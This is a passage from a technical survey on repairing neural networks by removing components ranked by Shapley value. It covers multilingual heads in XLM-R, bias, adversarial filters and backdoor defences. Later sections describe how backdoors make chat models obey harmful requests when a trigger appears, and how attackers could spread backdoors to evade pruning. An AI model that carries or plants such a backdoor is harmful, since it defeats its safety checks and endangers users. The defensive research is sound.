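| Chinese | 9 | 73.5 | 70.8 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 76.3 |
| Mean change | | | −3.49 | +0.44 | +1.59 | +1.59 |

The heads chosen by Shapley value were clearly better ones to remove than random heads, whose removal lowered accuracy by 3.49 points on average. The gradient ranking did as well as the Shapley values in Chinese and Hindi, but outside Chinese it raised accuracy by only 0.2 points on average. Removing the heads it chose raised accuracy by 3.7 points in Chinese and lowered it by 2.6 in Greek, so some of them mattered a lot, although Held and Yang suggest that the gradient ranking mostly picks heads that don't matter. A small gradient again did not predict the effect of switching a component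 off completely.

The random baseline is noisy. In Swahili, the ten networks that lost five random heads averaged 63.5%, while another random set that lost only four, to match the English list, averaged 60.7%. This gap makes the advantage over random removal uncertain for a single language, though not for the average of all 15.

The Shapley values measured in English worked as well on average as values measured separately in each language. An engineer could therefore measure them once, using only English labelled examples, and apply them to every language. In Chinese, removing the four heads chosen for English produced 2.8 of the 3.7 points gained by removing nine.

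However, the figures for Arabic, Bulgarian, Spanish, French, Hindi and Russian are identical in the last two columns, although these languages' own lists contain one to three more heads than the English list. A difference of only five answers would change a figure by a tenth of a point, so either the extra heads made almost no difference in six languages, or some figures appear in both columns by mistake. The comparison is worth repeating before relying on English values.

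### Results on tagging

On tagging, seven of the 13 languages had no heads with confidently negative values, so Held and Yang removed nothing. The other six all improved:

| Language | Heads removed | Complete | Random | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 4 | 75.1 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 76.6 |
| Greek | 4 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 72.8 |
| French | 2 | 81.3 | 81.4 | 81.1 | 82.6 |
| Hindi | 2 | 73.9 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 75.6 |
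| Urdu | 4 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 69.5 |
| Chinese | 18 | 50.2 | 55.3 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

The average gain over these six languages is 3.4 points, but it falls to 1.6 without Chinese. Held and Yang write that removing random heads was ineffective or harmful on both tasks, but in Chinese it produced about two fifths of the gain from removing heads chosen by Shapley value. If removing almost any 18 heads helps, the Chinese tagger probably has a more general problem than 18 harmful heads.

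English was one of the seven languages with no negative heads on tagging, so an engineer who computed Shapley values only for English would have removed nothing and missed all six improvements. Whether English values work for other languages depends on the task, and an engineer can find out only by testing some of those languages.

### Removing more heads

Held and Yang also kept removing heads in order of value, well past the harmful ones, and tracked accuracy on XNLI. Averaged over all stages, their ranking kept 5.8 points more accuracy than a random order and 0.6 more than the gradient ranking. Its lead over the gradient ranking peaked at 12.2 points, at 44% of the model's capacity. Since the average lead was so much smaller, the gradient ranking must have been close or ahead at many other stages.

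Their ranking used the truncated, early-stopped estimates. The plain Monte Carlo estimates did 1.6 points worse, which put them a full point behind the gradient ranking. For an engineer who wants to remove many heads, this experiment supports using values measured in mostly complete networks, but gives no reason to prefer ordinary Shapley values to gradients.

### Whether other languages cause the harm

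The results show that a few of XLM-R's heads lower its accuracy on XNLI. They are much weaker evidence that these heads do so because they specialise in other languages.

Removing four heads improved English by a point, although English was the only language in the fine-tuning data. Those heads might contain patterns from other languages, but fine-tuning could also have made them harmful for reasons unrelated to multilingual training. The gains also don't follow similarity to English. French gained 2.0 points and German 1.5, compared with 1.4 for Arabic and 1.3 for Turkish.

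Removing the four heads that are harmful in English brought most or all of the gain in every language except Swahili. This is evidence against interference coming from many heads that each serve a different language, because the harmful heads should then differ between languages too. Held and Yang attribute much of this pattern to the fifth head in layer six, which has a positive value only in Swahili, the language with the least training text of the 15. That head is among the two most harmful in each of the other 14 languages, which makes it the best candidate for a head that serves one language at the expense of others.

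To find out what the head does, Held and Yang looked at the words it attends to. In one Swahili example it connected the endings of two forms of the verb "to live", but it rarely did so elsewhere. Earlier work had suggested that a head attends to separators, the markers between sentences, when the pattern it has learned doesn't apply. Held and Yang found that every word attended mainly to separators in 56% of the Swahili examples and in an average of 41% of examples in the other languages, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points between languages.

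Held and Yang conclude that the head supports a rare Swahili pattern and often disturbs the other languages. The same figures also fit a simpler explanation. If attention to separators means that a head is inactive, this one is inactive more often in Swahili than in the other languages, so it could be a generally harmful head that does less damage in Swahili. That would also explain why removing it along with the other three English heads lowered Swahili accuracy by only 0.1 points.

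There is still good evidence that languages can harm each other. In *Interference Matrix*, Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer models on every pair of 83 languages. Adding a second language raised the loss in every case except Bosnian paired with Croatian. Low-resource languages tended both to be harmed more and to cause more harm, even with equal numbers of training sentences, so a harmful Swahili head is plausible. But the single-language and two-language models trained for the same number of steps, so each language in a pair got about half as much training, which probably explains part of the measured harm.

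XLM-R also covers 85 languages that Held and Yang didn't test, and a head that looks harmful in all 15 tested languages could be useful in one of the others. A more direct check would be to repeat the experiment on RoBERTa, a model of the same design trained only on English. If removing RoBERTa's heads with negative Shapley values also raised accuracy on English XNLI by about a point, the English result could be explained without interference from other languages.

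### Heads that handle particular grammar

Heads can specialise even in a model trained on one language. Fekete and Bjerva trained BERT and RoBERTa to identify which of two English sentences is grammatical. They trained only small added matrices and left the original weights fixed. For each of the 67 constructions that the sentences covered, they estimated the values of all 144 heads from 100 sentence pairs. They then sorted the constructions into ten groups by how similar their head values were.

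Six of the ten groups largely matched between the two models. One contained mostly constructions with words such as "himself" and "herself", which must agree with an earlier noun. Another contained sentences with words like "ever", which are grammatical only in certain contexts. The grouping procedure used no information about grammar, so the values contain information about what a head does.

Fekete and Bjerva then removed the ten heads most useful for one construction and tested the model on all the others. In three of the six BERT groups, accuracy fell significantly more on constructions from the same group than on the rest. Only two of 125 random groupings showed such a difference. In the other three groups, the relevant knowledge may be spread over more than ten heads, or the constructions may have less in common than their Shapley values suggest.

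This experiment shows a risk in removing heads to repair a model. A head that lowers average accuracy in a language may still handle a particular kind of sentence, and an engineer who checks only the average would not notice the loss. Because the experiment removed useful heads, it doesn't show that a head specialised in one construction harms another.

### Language-specific heads in newer models

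Other studies of heads and languages mostly use leave-one-out effects or gradients, which take less computation than Shapley values. In an early example, *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?* (2021), switching off one head raised the score for Korean-to-English translation by 0.03 and lowered the scores of other language pairs by up to 0.5. The Korean gain is too small to matter, but the difference between pairs suggests some specialisation.

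*Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (Naufil, 2026) followed up Held and Yang's work by studying Aya-23-8B, a language model for 23 languages. Naufil switched off each of the 384 heads in 12 of its layers, one at a time, and asked the model 500 questions in English and the same 500 in Hindi. Some removals corrected mistakes. For example, switching off any one of five heads corrected an answer about a 1923 treaty. Naufil sorted the heads into those that affect English, Hindi, both or neither, but listed only 12 as affecting neither, so very small changes in accuracy must count as an effect. Many of the labels could therefore change with another 500 questions. Testing a repair would also require removing several heads together, which Naufil didn't do.

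Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, scored all the heads of three models with a single pass forward and backward through the network. With a gate $g$ on each head, the score for a language is

$$s=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\,\left|g\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial g}\right|\cdot\mathbf{1}\!\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial g}<0\right)\right]$$

where $L(x)$ is the loss on text $x$ in that language. The second factor is 1 when turning the head up would lower the loss and 0 otherwise. The score therefore counts the help a head gives and ignores any harm. A head that only does harm scores zero, the same as one that does nothing, so the score can identify a language's useful heads but not its harmful ones.

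Mistral-7B often summarises an article in English when the article and the instructions are in another language. Liu and colleagues repaired this fault by removing attention heads that are useful in English. They switched off the top 5% of English heads for Spanish and Vietnamese and the top 1% for Hindi, Japanese and Thai, then tested the model on 100 articles in each language.

| Language | Right language, before | Right language, after | Summary score, before | Summary score, after |
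|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 67% | 100% | 57.4 | 71.7 |
| Vietnamese | 35% | 100% | 50.2 | 80.3 |
| Hindi | 74% | 100% | 70.2 | 85.6 |
| Japanese | 99% | 100% | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| Thai | 78% | 100% | 59.0 | 69.1 |

This result supports the specialised-head explanation more directly than Held and Yang's does, because the heads are useful in English and removing them helps other languages. But the repair seems to change only which language the model writes in. In Japanese, where the model already wrote in the right language 99% of the time, the summaries didn't improve. The experiment also compares the repaired model only with the complete one, so it doesn't show how much removing random heads would have helped.

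An engineer with labelled examples can train the gates instead of closing them. Liu and colleagues trained 14 to 20 gates per model on 200 examples of question answering, which took 30 seconds. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.4 points across the three models, compared with 1.4 points when they trained the same number of randomly chosen gates. The largest gain was in English, from 44.9% to 60.1% on Mistral-7B, so the gates were probably adapting the model to the task as well as the language. Held and Yang used 512 labelled examples per language just to rank heads. Training the gates on those examples would be a natural comparison and would take far less time than several days of sampling.

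Some heads matter mainly outside English. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a small set that connects the model's shared internal reasoning to its output in a particular language. Switching them off made accuracy on multilingual reasoning tests collapse. Shapley values measured only in English could miss the importance of such heads, which is another reason to test a repaired model in every language it has to serve.

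### Interference outside the attention heads

Held and Yang suspect that the seven languages with no harmful heads on tagging suffer from interference in the feed-forward layers, but they didn't test this. Wang and colleagues provide some support for the idea. They gave each language in their two-language models its own feed-forward or attention layers and measured how much of the lost performance this restored. The table shows average scores.

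| Model | Finding names | Tagging | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 86.9 | 91.4 | 62.0 |
| Two languages, all layers shared | 84.7 | 88.4 | 58.6 |
| Separate attention layers | 84.8 | 89.6 | 59.4 |
| Separate feed-forward layers | 86.5 | 90.5 | 60.9 |

Separate feed-forward layers recovered 68% to 82% of the loss, and separate attention layers 5% to 40%. But the feed-forward layers in these models have about twice as many weights as the attention layers, which may explain some of their advantage. Separate layers of either kind also greatly weakened transfer between languages. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on English and tested name-finding in the other language, the average score fell from 57.4 to 13.8 with separate feed-forward layers and to 16.7 with separate attention layers. Turning off heads in a shared model, as Held and Yang do, avoids this problem.

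Research on individual feed-forward neurons is less encouraging. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reports no consistent improvement on XNLI or question answering from changing the outputs of neurons specific to the language being tested, in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo. This doesn't rule out a repair, because the experiments didn't adjust the neurons of other languages that might be interfering.

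*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) comes closer to testing that possibility. Switching off the neurons most specific to one language barely changed the model's internal representation of another, except when the two languages' representations were already close. A less specialised group did affect other languages, so any interference from feed-forward layers is more likely to come from neurons that several languages share.

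Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, attribute interference to attention instead. They trained small models on one of 15 languages and later added English. They switched off units important for English grammar, with and without a translation into the first language placed before the English sentence. With the translation present, switching off attention units did less damage the more distant the first language was from English, with a correlation of −0.73 in the models that had trained longest on the first language alone. Switching off feed-forward units showed no such pattern. But attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information from one word to another, so any influence of the translation on the English sentence must pass through it. The experiment doesn't show where interference arises when the text contains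 only one language.

Held and Yang's method could test the feed-forward layers directly. XLM-R Base has 12 of them, each with 3,072 neurons. Measuring each neuron would take far too long, but dividing each layer into 12 groups of 256 would give 144 components, the same number as the attention heads. Grouping neurons that are active in the same languages would make it easier to see whether the harmful groups are used for other languages.

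## Repairing bias, adversarial weakness and backdoors

Removing harmful heads from XLM-R usually raised accuracy by a point or two. Engineers have obtained far larger changes by scoring a network on one specific fault, such as its errors on a group of people, the success of an attack, or its response to a trigger planted in training. Such large changes can also affect behaviour that the score doesn't measure, so the side effects matter as much as the gain.

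### A gender classifier that failed on Black women

Ghorbani and Zou trained a SqueezeNet classifier to predict gender from the celebrity photographs in CelebA. It was 98.0% accurate on CelebA test photographs, but 84.9% accurate on PPB, the balanced set of faces, and 54.7% accurate on the Black women in PPB, little better than guessing. They computed each filter's Shapley value for accuracy on PPB and switched off the filters with the most negative values. This raised accuracy to 81.9% on Black women and 91.7% on PPB as a whole.

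They computed the values on half of the PPB images and reported results for the other half, so they didn't fit the removals to the test faces. But both halves come from the same collection, so the repair might work less well on photographs taken under other conditions.

The averages also reveal a cost. With four groups of equal size, accuracy on the other three groups averaged

$$\frac{4\times 84.9-54.7}{3}=95.0\%\ \text{before},\qquad \frac{4\times 91.7-81.9}{3}=95.0\%\ \text{after}$$

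The total gain on PPB therefore equals the gain for Black women. Since Ghorbani and Zou also report a substantial improvement for white women, accuracy on men must have fallen in total by about as much as it rose for white women. The score is an average over the four groups, so gains for women could offset losses for men.

Removing the filters may therefore have worked partly by making the network predict "woman" more often. An engineer can get that effect by moving the classification threshold instead. A fair test would choose the best threshold on the first half of PPB and compare it with the filter removal on the second half. If the threshold did as well, computing thousands of Shapley values would have been unnecessary.

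Ghorbani and Zou report that accuracy on CelebA dropped "only a little", but they give no figure in the text. The gap between Black women and the average of the other groups narrowed from 40 points to 13. This is a large improvement without retraining, but the classifier still makes more than three times as many errors on Black women as on the others.

### Stereotypes in language models

Bias in a language model is harder to score than errors on faces, because the model is choosing between sentences and neither is the correct answer. StereoSet, a common benchmark, gives a model a stereotyped sentence, an anti-stereotyped one and an unrelated one. The stereotype score, $ss$, is the percentage of examples in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable than the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score, $lms$, is the percentage in which it prefers a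 meaningful sentence to the unrelated one, so 100 is ideal. A third score combines them:

$$icat = lms\times\frac{\min(ss,\,100-ss)}{50}$$

Ma, Scheible and colleagues (2023), in *Deciphering Stereotypes in Pre-Trained Language Models*, estimated the Shapley values of attention heads in six models, including BERT, RoBERTa and T5. They trained a small classifier on top of each frozen model to detect stereotyped sentences, switched heads off, and used the classifier's accuracy as the score instead of the stereotype score. The values show which heads help to detect stereotypes. Ma and colleagues expected the same heads to make the model prefer stereotypes, so they removed the heads with the highest values.

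The combined score improved in all six models. In T5-base, removing 62 heads raised it by 3.09 points, brought the stereotype score within 0.11 of the ideal, and improved the language modelling score.

However, the combined score can also rise when a model gets worse at language. A model with an lms of 90 and an ss of 60 scores 72. If damage brings its lms down to 80 and leaves it with no preference between the two kinds of sentence, it scores 80. Similarly, Flan-T5-base reached its best combined score after losing 131 heads, because a large fall in its stereotype score outweighed the lost language ability. Among the removals that didn't harm its language ability, removing 11 heads gave the best combined score.

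Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned the pruned BERT and RoBERTa on GLUE, a collection of English language tasks. Each pruned model did worse than the original on seven of eight tests, although they describe the performance as similar, if not better, on most tasks. The largest loss was 5.4 points, for RoBERTa on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The clearest gain was 3.3 points, for BERT on judging whether sentences are grammatical.

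Ma and colleagues also pruned BERT using RoBERTa's ranking of heads, and RoBERTa using BERT's. Heads in the same position are unlikely to do the same job in two separately trained models, yet the combined score still rose above that of the complete models, with 29 heads removed from BERT and 37 from RoBERTa. They suggest that rankings may transfer between models. The result could also mean that removing many heads of almost any kind weakens a model's preferences, in which case the choice of heads would matter less. Pruning the same number of random heads would help to distinguish the two explanations.

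### Why a probe can mislead a repair

*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) applied the approach to two text-generating models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, but achieved almost no repair. D'Souza recorded the output of every attention head for 4,229 pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, then trained a probe, a small separate network, to identify the stereotyped sentence in each pair from these outputs. The probe was right 73% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama.

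D'Souza estimated the heads' Shapley values for the probe's accuracy from 200 random orders, then the values of individual neurons within the top tenth of heads. Hiding about 5% of the neurons from the probe reduced its accuracy to chance. But when D'Souza switched off the neurons with the highest values in the models themselves, the stereotype scores barely moved:

| Model | Stereotype score, before | After | Language score, before | After |
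|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 55.97 | 55.85 | 90.78 | 90.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.22 | 57.68 | 91.14 | 90.97 |

The change in GPT-2 amounts to about five sentence pairs out of 4,229. The removal moved the score 2% of the way to the ideal of 50 in GPT-2 and 7% of the way in Llama.

A neuron can be valuable to the probe without causing the bias. The probe learns to use any information that distinguishes the sentences, even if the language model doesn't use it to choose its next word. A neuron that made stereotyped sentences less likely would also help the probe, and removing it would increase the bias. The Shapley calculation can't distinguish these neurons from ones that cause the bias, because it doesn't measure what the language model would write without them.

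Much of the information is also available outside the removed neurons, in the words themselves. D'Souza trained another probe on GPT-2's input embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the first layer, and it also identified the stereotyped sentence 73% of the time. Skip connections carry the embeddings past each layer, so later layers can still use the information after some neurons are turned off. In D'Souza's illustration, the removed neurons contribute half of a signal, and the other half still reaches the output.

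The difference in the scale of pruning may explain some of the disagreement with Ma and colleagues. D'Souza removed about 400 of GPT-2's 9,216 attention outputs, or 4%, while the best T5-base model had lost 43% of its encoder's heads.

Measuring activations directly had even less success. D'Souza looked for neurons in GPT-2 that were much more active for stereotyped words than for the alternatives, and found some that were up to 707,766 times as active, probably because their activation for the alternatives was close to zero. Switching off the 100 highest-ranked neurons of each type, one at a time, changed the likelihood of the stereotyped word by an average of 0.01% to 0.03%. Between 41% and 51% of the removals made the stereotyped word more likely.

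*Bias A-head?* (2023) also identifies biased attention heads, and reports that their attention changes more than other heads' when a counter-stereotype replaces a stereotype. This is evidence that the heads respond to stereotypes, but only removing them can show whether they cause biased output.

A more direct method would compute the Shapley values from each partial network's stereotype score, as Ghorbani and Zou do with accuracy on faces. The engineer would have to set a separate limit on how much language ability the network could lose. Otherwise the calculation would favour broken networks, which are equally likely to pick either sentence and so get a perfect stereotype score.

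### Filters that an attacker exploits

Ghorbani and Zou could measure vulnerability to adversarial examples directly. Their attack adjusts an image in 30 small steps, each making Inception-v3 more confident in a randomly chosen wrong label. No pixel value may change by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They scored partial networks by the attack's success rate minus accuracy on clean images, and removed the 16 filters with the highest Shapley values.

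Removing the 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, and the network again classified many of the altered images correctly. Accuracy on clean images fell from 74% to 67%. Removing 20 random filters doesn't change clean accuracy, so the 16 filters also helped the network classify clean images.

This repair protects against images that the attacker prepared for the complete network. Each image depends on that network's exact weights and succeeds only if the network gives it one particular label out of 1,000, so many changes to the network might make it fail. Testing the same images on the network with 16 randomly chosen filters removed would show how much of the protection comes from choosing the filters by Shapley value.

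An attacker who knows which filters were removed can run the same 30 steps on the repaired network. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that removing them is not an effective defence against an attacker with full access. The Shapley values identify the filters that one set of attack images exploits, and a new attack can exploit others.

The repair gave some protection against attackers who have no access to the network and prepare their images on a different one, hoping the attack transfers. The success rate of these attacks dropped by 37% on average. Ghorbani and Zou don't say whether this means 37 percentage points or 37% of the original rate. The two could differ a lot if few of the attacks succeeded before the repair.

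They compared both their repairs with neuron conductance, a gradient method. It gradually changes an input from a blank image to the real one and adds up how much of the resulting change in the output passes through each neuron.

| | Neuron Shapley | Neuron conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Bias: filters removed | many fewer than 105 | 105 |
| Bias: accuracy on PPB | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Attack: filters removed | 16 | 20 |
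| Attack: clean accuracy afterwards | 67% | 53.2% |

The attack's success rate fell equally with both methods, but ranking by conductance reduced clean accuracy three times as much. Shapley values had an advantage here because they work with any score, including one that subtracts clean accuracy. A gradient method such as conductance needs a score that changes smoothly with the neurons' outputs, and a success rate doesn't. Some of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from the score rather than from averaging over coalitions. The two methods took similar computing time. Ranking Inception-v3's filters for ordinary accuracy took 19 hours with conductance and 21 with Shapley values.

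### Removing a backdoor from an image classifier

A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants during training. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured square, to some of the training images and labels them with one chosen class. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but assigns any image with the trigger to the attacker's class. The network learns this response as a shortcut, often separate from its main task, so a few neurons may be responsible for most of it.

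The defender usually has the network but doesn't know the trigger. Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, deal with this by reconstructing it. Their method, ShapPruning, needs only one clean image per class:

1. For each class $c$, search for a mask $M_c$ and a pattern $T_c$ that make the network put the clean images in that class. The mask determines where and how strongly the pattern covers an image $a$, giving the altered image $a_c=(1-M_c)\odot a+M_c\odot T_c$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.
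2. Keep the mask small by minimising

$$\text{CE}(y_c,f(a_c))+\lambda\,|M_c|_1$$

The first term is low when the network $f$ gives the altered image the label $y_c$. The second is the total size of the mask, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$.
3. Find the class whose mask is unusually small. The backdoor lets a much smaller pattern change an image's predicted label to the attacker's class.
4. Add the reconstructed trigger to the clean images and estimate each neuron's Shapley value for the attack's success rate.
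5. Remove the neurons with the highest values, about 1% of the total, and fine-tune the network on the clean images.

Guan and colleagues say that 50 random orders are enough for step 4. They stop each order early once the success rate falls below a threshold such as 20%, and ignore the remaining neurons instead of recording zeros for them. After 30 orders, they tend to remove the neurons with the highest estimates first, so that these get more samples. The orders are then no longer uniformly random, and the results are not strictly Shapley values. But 46 of the top 50 neurons after 50 orders were among the top 70 in a run of 5,000 orders, compared with 27 for Ghorbani and Zou's method, also after 50 orders.

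The table shows four of the ten tests, in per cent.

| Trigger | Images | Accuracy, before | After | Attack success, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured square | CIFAR-10 | 86.05 | 85.63 | 99.57 | 0.06 |
| Coloured square | Traffic signs | 97.03 | 96.94 | 99.60 | 0.49 |
| Pair of glasses | Faces | 98.39 | 95.94 | 100.00 | 0.60 |
| Slight warping | Traffic signs | 98.21 | 97.54 | 98.10 | 0.93 |

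Attack success fell below 1% in all ten tests, and the largest loss of accuracy was 2.9 points. The reconstructed triggers differed from the real ones in shape and colour, but ranking the neurons with the real triggers gave very similar results. The method even removed the warping attack, which distorts each image differently and has no fixed pattern to reconstruct.

Earlier defences did much worse with so little data. With ten clean CIFAR-10 images, Neural Cleanse, which trains the network to ignore a reconstructed trigger, left attack success at 46%. Fine Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, cut accuracy from 86% to 35%. Neural Cleanse normally uses about a tenth of the training data, so the comparison favours ShapPruning, which was designed for few images. On the traffic-sign network, ShapPruning took about 21 minutes and Neural Cleanse took 12. More than half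 of ShapPruning's time went to reconstructing triggers.

Guan and colleagues also tested a version that uses no clean images. It reconstructs training images from the averages and variances stored in the network's normalisation layers. Because these images are imperfect, the defender removes only neurons that have a high value for the attack and a low value for ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 100% to 0.9%, and accuracy fell from 86.5% to 83.0%.

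### Repairing a network already in use

Fine-tuning makes it hard to tell how much of ShapPruning's success comes from removing the right neurons. *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (Guan, Liang and He, 2023) avoids this problem with TTBD, a method that has no fine-tuning step. TTBD repairs a network while the attacker is using it. The defender has only 100 unlabelled images that the network has received, about ten of which contain the trigger.

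TTBD first looks for the poisoned images. For each image, it temporarily removes neurons that respond strongly to that image but have low Shapley values for the whole batch, and counts how many of the 100 predictions change. A poisoned image activates the backdoor neurons, and removing those also changes the predictions for other poisoned images, so its count is usually higher. The defender keeps the six images with the highest counts.

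The method then estimates two values for each neuron from 40 random orders. One is its Shapley value for attack success on the six suspicious images, where success means that the network still gives its original prediction. The other is for ordinary accuracy on all 100 images, again using the network's own predictions as labels. For ordinary accuracy, TTBD averages the size of each marginal contribution and ignores the sign:

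$$\hat\phi_i=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr|$$

This keeps large positive and negative contributions from cancelling out. TTBD removes the neurons that rank high for the attack and low for accuracy. The second condition also protects neurons that help the network recognise genuine members of the attacker's class. Ranking by attack success alone may wrongly mark these neurons for removal.

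Guan and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They also replaced each part of the method in turn, which shows what the Shapley values contribute:

| Images treated as poisoned | Ranking of neurons | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | – | 92.31% | 88.18% |
| Chosen at random | Shapley | 83.73% | 65.23% |
| Detected | Activation | 88.17% | 16.37% |
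| Detected | Shapley | 89.67% | 2.32% |

Ranking neurons by how active they were on the suspicious images worked about as well as the Shapley ranking for four of the seven attacks, with attack success rates below 4%. But for two others, the attacks still succeeded 52% and 36% of the time, while the Shapley ranking never left a success rate above 3.3%. The Shapley ranking's main advantage was consistency, as in Ancona and colleagues' pruning tests with few images. Consistency matters here because the defender doesn't know which attack the network contains.

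The Shapley values can't make up for bad detection. With an existing detector called TeCo, TTBD worked on one type of network. On another, VGG19, TeCo detected poisoned images no better than chance, and the attack success rate was still 66% after the repair. With TTBD's own detector, it fell to 2.6%.

The repair also lowers accuracy more when the network is less accurate to begin with. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of images, accuracy fell from 54.3% to 50.1%. When only 1% of incoming images were poisoned, the defender had to combine 20 batches. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 then fell to 5.7%, and accuracy fell to 84.5%.

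### Backdoors in large language models

If a prompt contains a certain phrase, a backdoor can make a chat model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compares six ways of choosing which attention heads to remove when the trigger is unknown. Each removes the least informative heads while monitoring validation accuracy. Gradient-based ranking worked best against triggers based on sentence structure. Two other methods, one using reinforcement learning and one using uncertainty estimates, worked better when the trigger was a writing style, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which method to choose.

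Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested that gradient method and six other defences on five language models. They planted backdoors with four existing attacks and sent each model 712 harmful requests containing the trigger. The table shows the percentage of requests each model complied with, averaged over the attacks.

| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mean, five models |
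|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 65.2 |
| Weight pruning | 20.9 | 37.0 | 33.3 | 29.9 |
| Head pruning by gradient | 28.0 | 50.1 | 33.0 | 31.1 |
| Head pruning with adjusted attention (PURE) | 20.9 | 58.9 | 34.2 | 31.8 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 54.1 | 52.7 | 3.1 | 22.6 |
| DeCNIP | 9.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

With the earlier pruning methods, attacks still succeeded about 30% of the time on average. Two of these methods, weight pruning and gradient-based head pruning, also greatly reduced the models' other abilities. Weight pruning is meant to make models smaller, so its poor result is not surprising.

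Li and colleagues' own method, DeCNIP, begins like ShapPruning by searching for a phrase that triggers the harmful behaviour. It then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests containing the trigger with its average activation on ordinary prompts and harmful requests without the trigger. It flags neurons whose activation rises sharply or changes sign when the trigger is present, about 0.1% of the total, and multiplies their weights by a small factor instead of removing them.

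Li and colleagues didn't remove these neurons because very small factors kept attack success low but sharply reduced scores for coding and conversation. Even 0.1% of a model's neurons can include many that are needed for other tasks. A large change in activation doesn't show whether a neuron is dispensable. A Shapley value for ordinary performance could help measure that.

The DeCNIP experiments did not test Shapley pruning, so its results on image classifiers may not carry over to language models. Calculating Shapley values for every neuron in a seven-billion-weight model would be impractical, but 0.1% of the neurons is several hundred, about the number that a Shapley calculation can handle. An engineer could use DeCNIP's activation test to shortlist suspect neurons, then compute each one's Shapley values for attack success and ordinary performance, as TTBD does. Removing only the neurons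 that matter for the attack but not for ordinary performance might preserve more of the model's abilities.

### What a repair report should show

A repair report should give the gain on fresh data. Ma and colleagues reported the combined score for the number of removed heads that made it highest. The report should also give the size of the test. If none of 712 triggered requests succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence. A second test set from another source would show whether the repair works beyond one collection of photographs or prompts. In Li and colleagues' tests, the 712 requests came from separate collections, but the attacker and the defender drew their harmful training prompts from a single collection.

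An evaluation should compare the gain from a repair with the gains from random removals and from simpler versions of the method. Replacing one step at a time, as Guan and colleagues did with TTBD, shows which step produces the gain. For a binary classifier, the comparison should also include shifting the decision threshold.

Side effects should be reported separately for each group, task or ability, because an average can hide them, as it did on PPB. How much a side effect matters also depends on how common the fault is. If a successful attack is as bad as an ordinary error, the adversarial repair is worthwhile only when more than about one image in 15 carries the original attack, because the repair lowers accuracy on clean images by 7 points and prevents nearly all of those attacks. On the same assumption, ShapPruning, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.4 points, is worthwhile if as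 few as one image in 240 contains the trigger.

When the fault involves an attacker, the report should include results from attacks designed to defeat the repair. For adversarial examples, the tester reruns the original attack on the repaired network with the same number of steps and the same limit on pixel changes. For a backdoor, the tester can search the repaired network for a new trigger. Blocking the original trigger is not enough, because Li and colleagues found that unrelated strings of characters often activated a backdoor as reliably as the attacker's own phrase.

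The tester should also plant new backdoors designed to evade the defence. An attacker who controls training could use several target classes, so that no single mask stands out as unusually small, or spread the backdoor over neurons that the network needs for ordinary images. Dropout, which switches off random components during training, might help spread it. When Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with half of its filters off at any time, it became more robust to losing its most valuable filters, although removing the top 30 still destroyed its accuracy. A backdoor trained in this way might survive the removal of 1% of the neurons. Li and colleagues tested only attacks that existed before their defence, so their results don't show how it would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

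Finally, so that others can repeat the repair, the report should list the removed components, the constant that replaced their output, and any fine-tuning. If the engineer only weakened the components, the report should also give the exact factor. Li and colleagues list DeCNIP's factor as 0.01 in their table of settings but recommend 0.1 as the default elsewhere, and in their tests the choice affected both attack success and the abilities the model kept.

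## Why harmful components exist, and finding them without Shapley values

Removing a component from a trained network can improve it, even though training adjusts every weight to reduce the network's error. Poor training is one possible reason, but even a network that has learned several tasks as well as it can may contain a head that hurts one of them.

### How successful training can leave a harmful head

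*Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) shows this with a model small enough to solve exactly. It has three input features, U, V and W, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. In task A, the network receives U and V and should ignore U and output bV. In task B, it receives U and W and should output aU + cW.

The network adds up the outputs of three attention heads. Each head can respond to any feature, and the final output is $w_UU+w_VV+w_WW$, where each weight is a total over the three heads. Because the features are independent and average zero, the mean squared errors on the two tasks are

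$$R_A=w_U^2+(w_V-b)^2,\qquad R_B=(w_U-a)^2+(w_W-c)^2$$

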